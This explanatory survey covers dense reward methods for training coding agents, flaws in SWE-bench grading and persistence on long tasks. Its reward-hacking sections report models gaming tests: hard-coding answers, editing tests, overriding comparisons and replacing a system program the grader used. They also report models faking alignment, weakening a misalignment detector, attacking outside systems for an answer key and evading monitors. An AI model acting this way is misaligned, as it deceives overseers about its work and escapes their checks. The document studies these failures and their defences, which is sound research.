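SWE-MILE rewards changes that bring a repair closer to completion. It measures progress after step t as

Φ_t = 0.05 N_t + 0.2 (p_t − 0.1 [b_t > 0] − 0.5 b_t).

N_t is the extent to which the agent has found the relevant files. A file counts as 0.2 when its path appears in search results and 1 when the agent sees its contents. p_t is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b_t is the share of previously passing tests that now fail. The bracket equals 1 if the agent has broken anything and 0 otherwise.

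The reward for each step is the change it causes in Φ, Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}. Opening the same file again therefore adds no reward, and breaking a function in order to repair it adds none overall. Earlier steps also receive a discounted share of later changes, since a correct edit often depends on a good search before it.

In attempt A, suppose there is one relevant file and one fail-to-pass test, and the agent breaks one of 50 other tests. Cui and colleagues compute the ordinary advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts. With two passes among the other seven, this gives −0.29 for every step. Adding the milestone credit changes it as follows:

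| Step in attempt A | Final result only | With milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Opens the right file | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Corrects the rule | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| Breaks the month display | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Submits | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The correction still has a negative advantage, but a much smaller one. In an attempt that passed, the same correction would receive extra credit.

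A second sandbox finds p_t and b_t by repeating the agent's edits and running the tests while the agent keeps working. The agent never sees the results. Repair tasks needed about four of these runs per attempt, which delayed each attempt by two seconds on average.

The full method scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% for a version without milestones. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores were 39.3% and 34.7%. Removing the test milestones lowered performance more than removing the file milestones, but both kinds helped.

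SWE-MILE also improved results on tasks in which the agent writes a whole software package, but checking progress on these tasks took much more computing time. Each attempt needed about 27 five-minute test runs. They ran in parallel, but totaled more than two hours of testing for about half an hour of agent work.

The file milestone's list of relevant files can come from the developers' accepted fix, so an agent that finds a valid repair in other files gets less credit. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that their test score gives equal weight to all tests of the same kind.

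### Restarting from a saved point

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes where attempts start. The system saves the agent's conversation and the full contents of its virtual disk after every turn. The two must match when the agent resumes, so if the conversation shows that the agent installed a package, for example, the restored disk must contain that package.

During training, the model attempts each task twice from the beginning and continues each attempt three times, for a total of eight attempts. If either original attempt passes, the continuations resume from points that the model selects. If both fail, the model reads the test diagnostics, chooses promising points to resume from and writes the first new turn of each continuation. It then continues without the diagnostics.

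A successful continuation of a failed attempt gets an advantage of +1. The first success in each set of continuations also reinforces the steps it kept from the failed attempt. If the agent resumed attempt A after step 3 and submitted, the correct repair would earn credit.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with SPROUT and with ordinary GRPO, using eight attempts per task in both cases:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE benchmark | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time per training step |
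|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT was faster because continuations reuse earlier work. Part of its lead over GRPO comes from GRPO making the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. SPROUT solved about four more of the 113 DeepSWE tasks than the untrained model did. Its ten-point lead over GRPO on the hard version of SWE-bench Pro amounts to five tasks, because that version has only 51.

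Most of the benefit seems to come from the new first turn. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna and no training, SPROUT solved 85.8% of DeepSWE tasks. When the agent resumed from a saved point without this new turn, it solved 49.6%, only slightly more than the 46.0% it had solved on its first attempts. Hiding the test diagnostics and showing only whether each attempt had passed reduced the score to 53.1%.

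The method depends on detailed information from the hidden tests. Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to mention those tests in the new turn, and a judge filters out turns that do. The system forbids background processes because it saves only the disk. Tasks that need a server to keep running between turns would require a different way of saving the machine's state.

### A second attempt after a failed patch

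*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a second attempt when its patch fails. The model restarts from the original code, with the failed patch and the test output in its context. The two attempts keep separate rewards, so a failure followed by a success scores 0 and 1. GRPO then compares all first and second attempts at the same task.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,518 R2E-Gym tasks. The table shows its results on SWE-bench Verified, where all the models saw the test output before trying again:

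| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| GRPO without second attempts | 38.9% | 48.5% |
| Second attempts without information about the failure | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% |

FC-SWE had up to twice as many training attempts as GRPO, so comparing the two does not control for compute. The third row is a better control because it also includes second attempts. It suggests that about half of the improvement on first attempts came from extra practice. Information about failures made a larger difference to second attempts.

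Models do not automatically make good use of information from a failed attempt. The model trained with GRPO solved 18.6% of the remaining tasks when it started afresh, but only 15.7% when it saw its failed patch and the test output. With FC-SWE, seeing the patch and output instead raised the share solved from 17.0% to 19.0%.

These results are averages over three rounds of testing, but each method was trained only once. The researchers also used 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose which saved version of the model to report. Outside a benchmark, an agent usually cannot see the tests used to judge its work, so the results on second attempts may not carry over to ordinary use.

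### Credit across a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long attempt may not fit. Context compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. If the summary leaves out an important file name or error message, the agent may repeat work or fail.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much summaries affect a coding agent's performance by changing only the model that wrote them. The agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with summaries from another Qwen model.

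CompactionRL trains the agent to write better summaries as part of its task. The experiment with GLM-4.7-Flash limited the context to about 64,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remained, the model summarized its progress, then continued with the original task, the summary and usually its last two turns. It could do this up to three times in one attempt.

The summaries share the reward for the finished task instead of getting their own quality score, because it is hard to know in advance which details the agent will need. Training must then connect that reward to text the model wrote before one or more summaries.

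Li and colleagues use PPO, in which later results count for less the further away they are. They split each attempt into segments at the summaries. If every segment simply received the final reward at its own end, an action shortly before the first summary would appear close to the result, even if the agent worked for another 20,000 tokens. The researchers correct the advantage of each token by calculating

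A = (γλ)^M × A_segment,

where A_segment is the advantage calculated within the segment and M is the number of tokens that the model generates in later segments. With γλ = 0.9999 and M = 20,000, the multiplier is about 0.14. This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to pass information back through the segments one by one.

They also average the training loss over tokens instead of segments. An attempt with three summaries has seven segments, four of work and three of summary, so averaging over segments would give it far more influence than an attempt without a summary.

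On 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CompactionRL raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 50.5% to 56.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, gained 6.6 points to reach 66.4%. Both baselines used compaction without this training, so the gains combine better summaries with the general benefit of practising the tasks. For GLM-4.7-Flash, using summaries from Qwen3.5-27B had helped almost as much as the full training. Li and colleagues report that the method was also used to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

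### Scores that need no execution

Running tests requires a working environment, which many code changes lack. SWE-RL, introduced in 2025, instead rewards a patch for its similarity to the one the project's developers accepted. The comparison is fast and gives partial credit, but it measures wording rather than behaviour. For example, a correct leap-year fix that calls Python's `calendar.isleap(year)` may score low because it looks nothing like the accepted patch, while a copy of the accepted patch with 400 mistyped as 40 would score high despite being wrong.

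A learned verifier can recognise different solutions. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read an entire attempt and answer YES if it solved the task or NO if it did not. The probability of YES relative to NO becomes a score s between 0 and 1. The training labels came from tests, so building the verifier still required execution.

They then used the verifier's score, s, to train a coding agent with 30 billion parameters. The reward was 1 + s for an attempt that passed the tests, s for one that failed and s − 0.5 for one that never finished. A failed attempt therefore could not receive a higher reward than a successful one, but two failed attempts could receive different rewards.

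After about 100 training steps, the agent trained on the combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. An agent trained only on the learned score improved faster at first but levelled off below the combined-reward agent, which also scored highest on four other benchmarks. Although the runs had equal numbers of steps, they did not use equal compute, because the verifier had to read every attempt.

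A verifier can be good at choosing the best of several attempts and still be a poor training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two that improved such choices by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with the first worked, while training with the second collapsed. They examined two properties that might explain the difference:

- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The first verifier had an AUC of 0.764 and the second 0.669.
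- Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate. If attempts scored around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, for example, that gap is 0.3. The average gap was 0.077 for the first verifier and 0.210 for the second.

Choosing the best attempt depends only on which score is highest, but reinforcement learning also uses the scores of the other attempts. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used an existing reward model for code to train a model over several rounds of revision. Training with the reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while training with test results remained stable.

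Rubrics make the judgement more specific. In SWE-TRACE, a model writes a checklist for each task, and a second model scores attempts against it. The final reward combines that score with the test result. When Cui and colleagues reimplemented the method, the agent trained with it scored 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for one trained with GRPO. Both the checklist writer and the judge used a 27-billion-parameter model, three times the size of the agent, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. A checklist can also encode one expected solution and penalise others.

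### Agents that write their own tests

If no tests exist, an agent can write some. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to alternate between writing a program and writing tests for it. After each round, the model receives the results and can revise both.

ReVeal rewards the model's tests according to the share that a known correct solution passes. This prevents the model from inventing wrong expected answers, but it also encourages trivial tests, such as checking that 2024 is a leap year, which are valid but reveal little. ReVeal therefore also gives the tests credit for any improvement in the next version of the program. The program written before the tests gets no credit for their validity, because the model could then benefit from writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

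With eight turns per problem, ReVeal solved 37.7% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. A version without the separate rewards for tests and revisions solved 36.1%. On another set, CodeContests, the two versions solved 30.4% and 27.4%. The separate rewards also stopped the model from breaking correct programs during revision, which the other version did in 1.3% of cases on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests.

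Both versions received credit for the share of official tests that their final program passed, so the experiment measures the value of rewards for individual turns, not of partial credit in general. Training requires a correct solution to check the model's tests. The model has no such solution at test time, but it continued to improve over 25 turns despite having trained with only three.

### The cost of denser signals

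Five of these methods have a direct comparison with training on the final pass or fail, but only some of the comparisons use similar amounts of compute:

| Method | Gain over pass-or-fail training | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|
| VeRPO, by Wang and colleagues | 3.1 points on average over six benchmarks | Same number of attempts and less than 0.02% more training time |
| SPROUT, by Liu and colleagues | 7.1 points on the DeepSWE benchmark | Same number of attempts and 39.5% less time per step |
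| SWE-MILE, by Cui and colleagues | 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified | Same number of attempts, plus extra test runs |
| SWE-RM, by Shum and colleagues | 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified | Similar number of steps, plus a model that reads every attempt |
| FC-SWE, by Liufu and colleagues | Nearly 3 points on first attempts at SWE-bench Verified | Up to twice as many attempts |

VeRPO is the cleanest comparison, though it did not involve repository repairs. SPROUT used no more attempts than GRPO, but it had access to detailed test diagnostics. The gains come from different models and benchmarks, so we can't rank the methods by the size of their gains.

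Extra signals bring back some of the problems of learned preference rewards. *The Verification Horizon* argues that every verifier is a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. This applies to a final test suite too, but each additional reward gives the model another target to exploit. File milestones and similarity scores can also favour the developers' route to a solution over an equally good one.

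Most of these methods therefore keep the final test result as the main reward. Cui and colleagues found that giving their milestones more weight improved performance at first and then reduced it, and that the test milestones did more damage when weighted too heavily. *CUA-SWE* is more cautious. It records how many tests an agent has passed along the way, but leaves this count out of the reward by default.

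## When code passes the tests but is wrong

A test suite used as the reward can accept wrong code (a false positive) or reject correct code (a false negative). Both can happen even when the agent is trying to do the task. Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which the agent learns to satisfy the tests instead of doing the task, much as policies in preference training learn to exploit a reward model. Stricter tests catch more wrong code but tend to reject more correct code too, and they can't prevent reward hacking if the agent can rewrite them.

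### A special case that earns full reward

The four leap-year tests used earlier expect True for 2024 and 2000, and False for 2023 and 1900. This invented function passes all of them:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

A leap-year function can pass the tests and get the same reward as a correct function (V = 1) even though it contains no rule about leap years and gives the wrong answer for 2028. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 is much closer to correct but gets no reward.

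Training favours such shortcuts because they often pass more reliably than genuine attempts. Suppose 40% of attempts at a task are correct, but an overly strict test fails 30% of these. Another 5% use an exploit that always passes. The other 55% contain mistakes, and 10% of these pass anyway. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the mean reward is 0.385. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is +0.65 for correct code, −0.59 for a mistake and +1.26 for an exploit, so each exploit gets about twice as much reinforcement as each correct solution.

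On hard tasks, a rare exploit can quickly become dominant. Suppose no honest attempt passes and 1% of attempts use the exploit. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one exploit 15% of the time, so a training step with 32 groups has about five such groups. Only these groups have differences in reward, so they alone determine the update. If one attempt in a group passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Once 10% of attempts use the exploit, four in five groups contain it. An exploit that works in many environments is reinforced even more, because successes on unrelated tasks all reward the same few lines of code.

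In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked in nearly every attempt by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps. Because the prompt described the exploits, the experiment shows how quickly a model can come to use an exploit it has been told about, but not how long it would take to discover one.

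### Passing patches that are wrong

SWE-bench Verified's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the developers' tests on the passing patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. The best agent's score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%.

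The researchers then used their tool, PatchDiff, to look for errors that the developers' tests would miss. PatchDiff gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards any test whose results vary on the same patch. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patches.

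One of these patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy could not create a point with real coordinates because a check wrongly identified them as imaginary. The developers corrected the check, whereas the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This made the user's example work, but it also let SymPy create points with imaginary coordinates.

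A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate counts only the certain errors, so the true figure could be higher. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, so most of these errors are probably ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to game the grader.

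### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a broader standard than correctness. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

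Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automated grader. The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to be rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR calls this weak evidence because the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

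Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, and others only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, but a reward based only on tests does not favor code that maintainers find readable, so there is no reason to expect training on it to close this gap.

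### Right patches that fail

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because models had been exposed to its tasks in training and partly because of false negatives, where correct solutions fail the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a valid solution need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task statement did not mention.

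One task is to add support for Python's type hints to the code checker pylint. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem statement doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a SymPy function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

OpenAI chose tasks that models found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks in that sample make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers found fewer false negatives. They checked failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected valid work.

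Faulty tests also make memorisation more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one of them, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's chain of thought showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. In training, such a test would reward a model for recalling or guessing the name and give zero to an equally good solution without it.

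OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers flagged 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a process led by AI agents flagged 200. The two reviews differed most over tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-led process in 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

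### Tasks that only cheating can pass

It is hard to tell from a passing score whether an agent solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore uses tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the task statement. The researchers had a language model alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 programming contest problems. In one version of each task, one expected value is wrong; for example, a leap-year test might expect True for 1900. In the other version, a new test contradicts an existing one. The researchers told the agents to follow the statement, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong.

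GPT-5 still passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. The agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They changed how the program compares values, so that a comparison succeeded whatever the result.
- They made the program keep track of earlier calls and give different answers to the same input.
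- They wrote special cases for the tested inputs.

On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even an agent looking for a shortcut takes longer to understand a difficult codebase.

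These rates do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed. Some passes may also happen because the agent is confused about which instruction to follow. An agent that sees one unexpected value in a test might assume the statement left out a requirement. Contradictory tests are harder to mistake for a requirement, and GPT-5 passed fewer of those.

Other evaluations found similar behaviour on tasks that could be solved legitimately. METR reported in June 2025 that leading models such as o3 cheated in its research engineering tests in increasingly sophisticated ways, including tampering with how the tests measured time. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller study of five models, found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Newer models have also cheated. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an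 Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in one of METR's 2026 tests, although its instructions prohibited workarounds.

Tests of finished models cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) tested this directly in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* by training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on coding environments with many different weaknesses. Both models learned to exploit the weaknesses without first being told about the exploits. On tests outside the training set, including ImpossibleBench, they then attempted hacks much more often than the same models without this training. The habit carried over unevenly, and in unfamiliar environments the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed.

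### Anthropic's study of what else a model learns

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. When narrow training on bad behaviour has this effect, it is called "emergent misalignment". Anthropic investigated it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about possible exploits, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic articles and papers that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to those exploits, and ran six tests of misalignment.

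The model learned to hack, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also developed other behaviors that it had not been trained to show. It began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

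After preference training, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. In their summary of the study, Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but it develops much less of the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against hacking led to the most misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to see itself as breaking rules only when it hacks against instructions. Anthropic says it uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for hacks that its other checks miss.

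### Replications and limits in 2026

Anthropic's environments and model weights are private, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Most of the models learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Among the runs whose prompts described the exploits, the most misaligned had average misalignment rates of 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests.

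With synthetic documents instead, the highest average was 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, in which the model can fabricate evidence against a colleague to gain influence. One model did so in 65% of trials. The documents alone had already raised misalignment in two of the four models, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of it.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment, although their models hacked often and GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Severe warnings against hacking made no difference. The models could develop emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning them on bad examples produced it. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suggest that teaching a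 model about hacking through documents may lead it to treat hacking as a trait of a malicious character. But they acknowledge their training may have been too short or too narrow.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result. Their model became more misaligned as it learned to hack, and misalignment did not increase in runs where it never learned to hack. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level in those runs.

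The researchers also tested whether documents could inoculate a model against misalignment. They trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. Its final misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated views on hacking are therefore a poor guide to how further training will affect it.

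Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. When there was no evident grader to satisfy, however, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage.

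In these studies, training on hackable tasks quite consistently led to more hacking on other tasks with a visible score. The evidence that it also makes models behave badly in general is weaker and depends on the model and the training method. The result from Qi and colleagues falls between the two, because the misconduct was severe but still aimed at getting a reward. Ordinary alignment tests without a grader would have missed most of it.

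### Defences and their costs

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on ImpossibleBench, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests as feedback. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases or alter comparisons.

An agent that controls the machine running the tests can make wrong code pass even when the test files are protected. Yudelson and Ivanov built an environment with many tests that could not be overwritten or special-cased, expecting that a model would need careful reasoning to get around them. GPT-OSS instead learned to replace a system program that the grader relied on, so that every run counted as a success. Grading in a separate, clean sandbox would prevent this, but it requires starting another sandbox for every attempt.

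Code that hard-codes answers is less likely to pass when the tests vary. Suppose the leap-year grader draws 20 random years between 1600 and 3000 for each attempt and compares the answers with those of a trusted program. The function that recognises only 2000 and 2024 would pass about 0.4% of the time. The function that checks only for divisibility by 4 would pass about 85% of the time, because the years it gets wrong are rare. Random tests are good at catching hard-coded answers, but someone still has to choose awkward cases such as 1900 to catch honest mistakes. The method also needs a trusted program to supply the answers. When PatchDiff used the developers' patch as that program, it flagged many differences that nobody could confidently call errors.

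A second model can review each attempt for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task, and the monitor accepted its claim that this was for "backward compatibility". Reading the chain of thought does not always reveal cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that the reasoning more often omitted the hack when training used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model.

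Reviews can be used to lower the reward for exploits. If a monitor catches half of all exploits and gives them zero, an exploit still earns 0.5 on average, while honest work earns only 0.2 on a task with a 20% success rate. Giving detected exploits −1 instead brings the average down to zero, but undetected exploits still earn full reward, so training may favour the ones the monitor misses. A harsh penalty also does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags honest work.

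Clearer instructions cost almost nothing, and some worked well on ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
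| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. These figures are for models that had finished training, but during training the reward can override an instruction. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a warning against hacking. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, and the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning.

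Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the consequences of hacking, not prevent it. The resulting model may still write bad code, and Jose and Stastny point out that the method can make a model learn to hack faster. Its reliability is also uncertain. In a replication by Golechha and colleagues, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, though they agree that the differences were too uncertain to say much. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts.

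### Whether a faulty test is easier to repair

The case for verifiable rewards is that developers can correct specific failures. If a wrong patch passes the tests, a developer can add a test that it fails and rescore every earlier attempt. Masud and colleagues note that rewards based on tools such as compilers and tests are deterministic and do not depend on a model, whereas learned evaluators can drift as models change. Repairing a training environment can also prevent harmful behavior. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in theirs, the models did not learn to hack or become more misaligned.

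But somebody has to notice the fault. SWE-bench Verified was public and heavily used, and three engineers had screened each task, yet OpenAI did not publish its audit until 18 months after the benchmark's release. Training collections are far larger, with up to about 800,000 tasks, and get much less scrutiny. Failures of learned rewards are sometimes easier to see. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, while a special case in otherwise working code can go unnoticed until someone tries an input that the tests left out.

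Some faults also have no clear fix. More tests cannot settle what a program should do when the task statement leaves it open, and few tests measure whether a maintainer would want to keep the code. Correcting a test also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, since hacking carries over to new environments. Checked rewards are easier to repair one task at a time, but this helps developers only if they find the faults before the policy learns to exploit them.

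## Persistence on long tasks

Even a perfect test suite rewards an agent only for finishing the task, and an agent can go wrong at many points in a long task. Persistence means continuing to make useful progress over many steps, which includes noticing and recovering from errors. For example, an agent fixing the calendar program might break the month display, see the failure when it reruns the tests, and repair the display before submitting.

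An agent can also act for longer without persisting, for instance by reading the installation guide ten times. Most of the extra turns that ordinary GRPO produced in the SWE-MILE experiments were probably of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar distinction between tasks, counting 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows about the earlier attempts can understand.

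### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n, and the agent has even odds of finishing a task of length

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If steps fail independently and any failure fails the task, an agent with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, that length is about 693 steps. The difference is hard to see in a short test, because the two agents would complete a ten-step task about 90% and 99% of the time.

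Real errors are often repairable. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, only e(1 − r) of its steps are fatal. With e = 1%, the effect of recovery is large:

| Errors repaired | Fatal errors per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore increases the length of task an agent can complete as much as making a tenth as many errors would. Repairs add little work if the agent notices its errors early. The agent in the third row makes about seven errors over 693 steps, and repairing six of them at ten steps each adds less than a tenth to the work. An error that goes unnoticed for 200 steps takes much more work to repair, since the agent may have built on it.

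### Earlier mistakes in the context

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models execute long tasks. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave the model everything it needed, including a dictionary in the prompt that paired words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task is no harder on the hundredth turn than on the first, though the conversation is longer.

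Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect at the start. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more new errors when they could see more old ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Making the model larger did not remove the effect.

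When models wrote a chain of thought before answering, errors in the history no longer made further errors more likely. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

This study does not show how much of the benefit came from reinforcement learning. Its Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so comparing the two modes changes the amount of reasoning but not the weights. Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning, as it did in R1-Zero, but this comparison does not test the effect of that training. The commercial models differ in far more than their use of reasoning. The task also measures steady execution more than recovery from errors, because it has no tests to run and no failed commands to investigate.

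Liufu and colleagues' software repair experiments come closer to testing the effect of training. Their GRPO-trained model did worse when it was shown a failed patch and asked to try again than when it started afresh. The model trained on such second attempts did slightly better when shown the failed patch. The differences were small, but they are consistent with the idea that an agent has to be trained to recover from its own mistakes.

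### METR's November 2026 update

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest evaluation of public models, with a focus on abilities that could speed up AI research.

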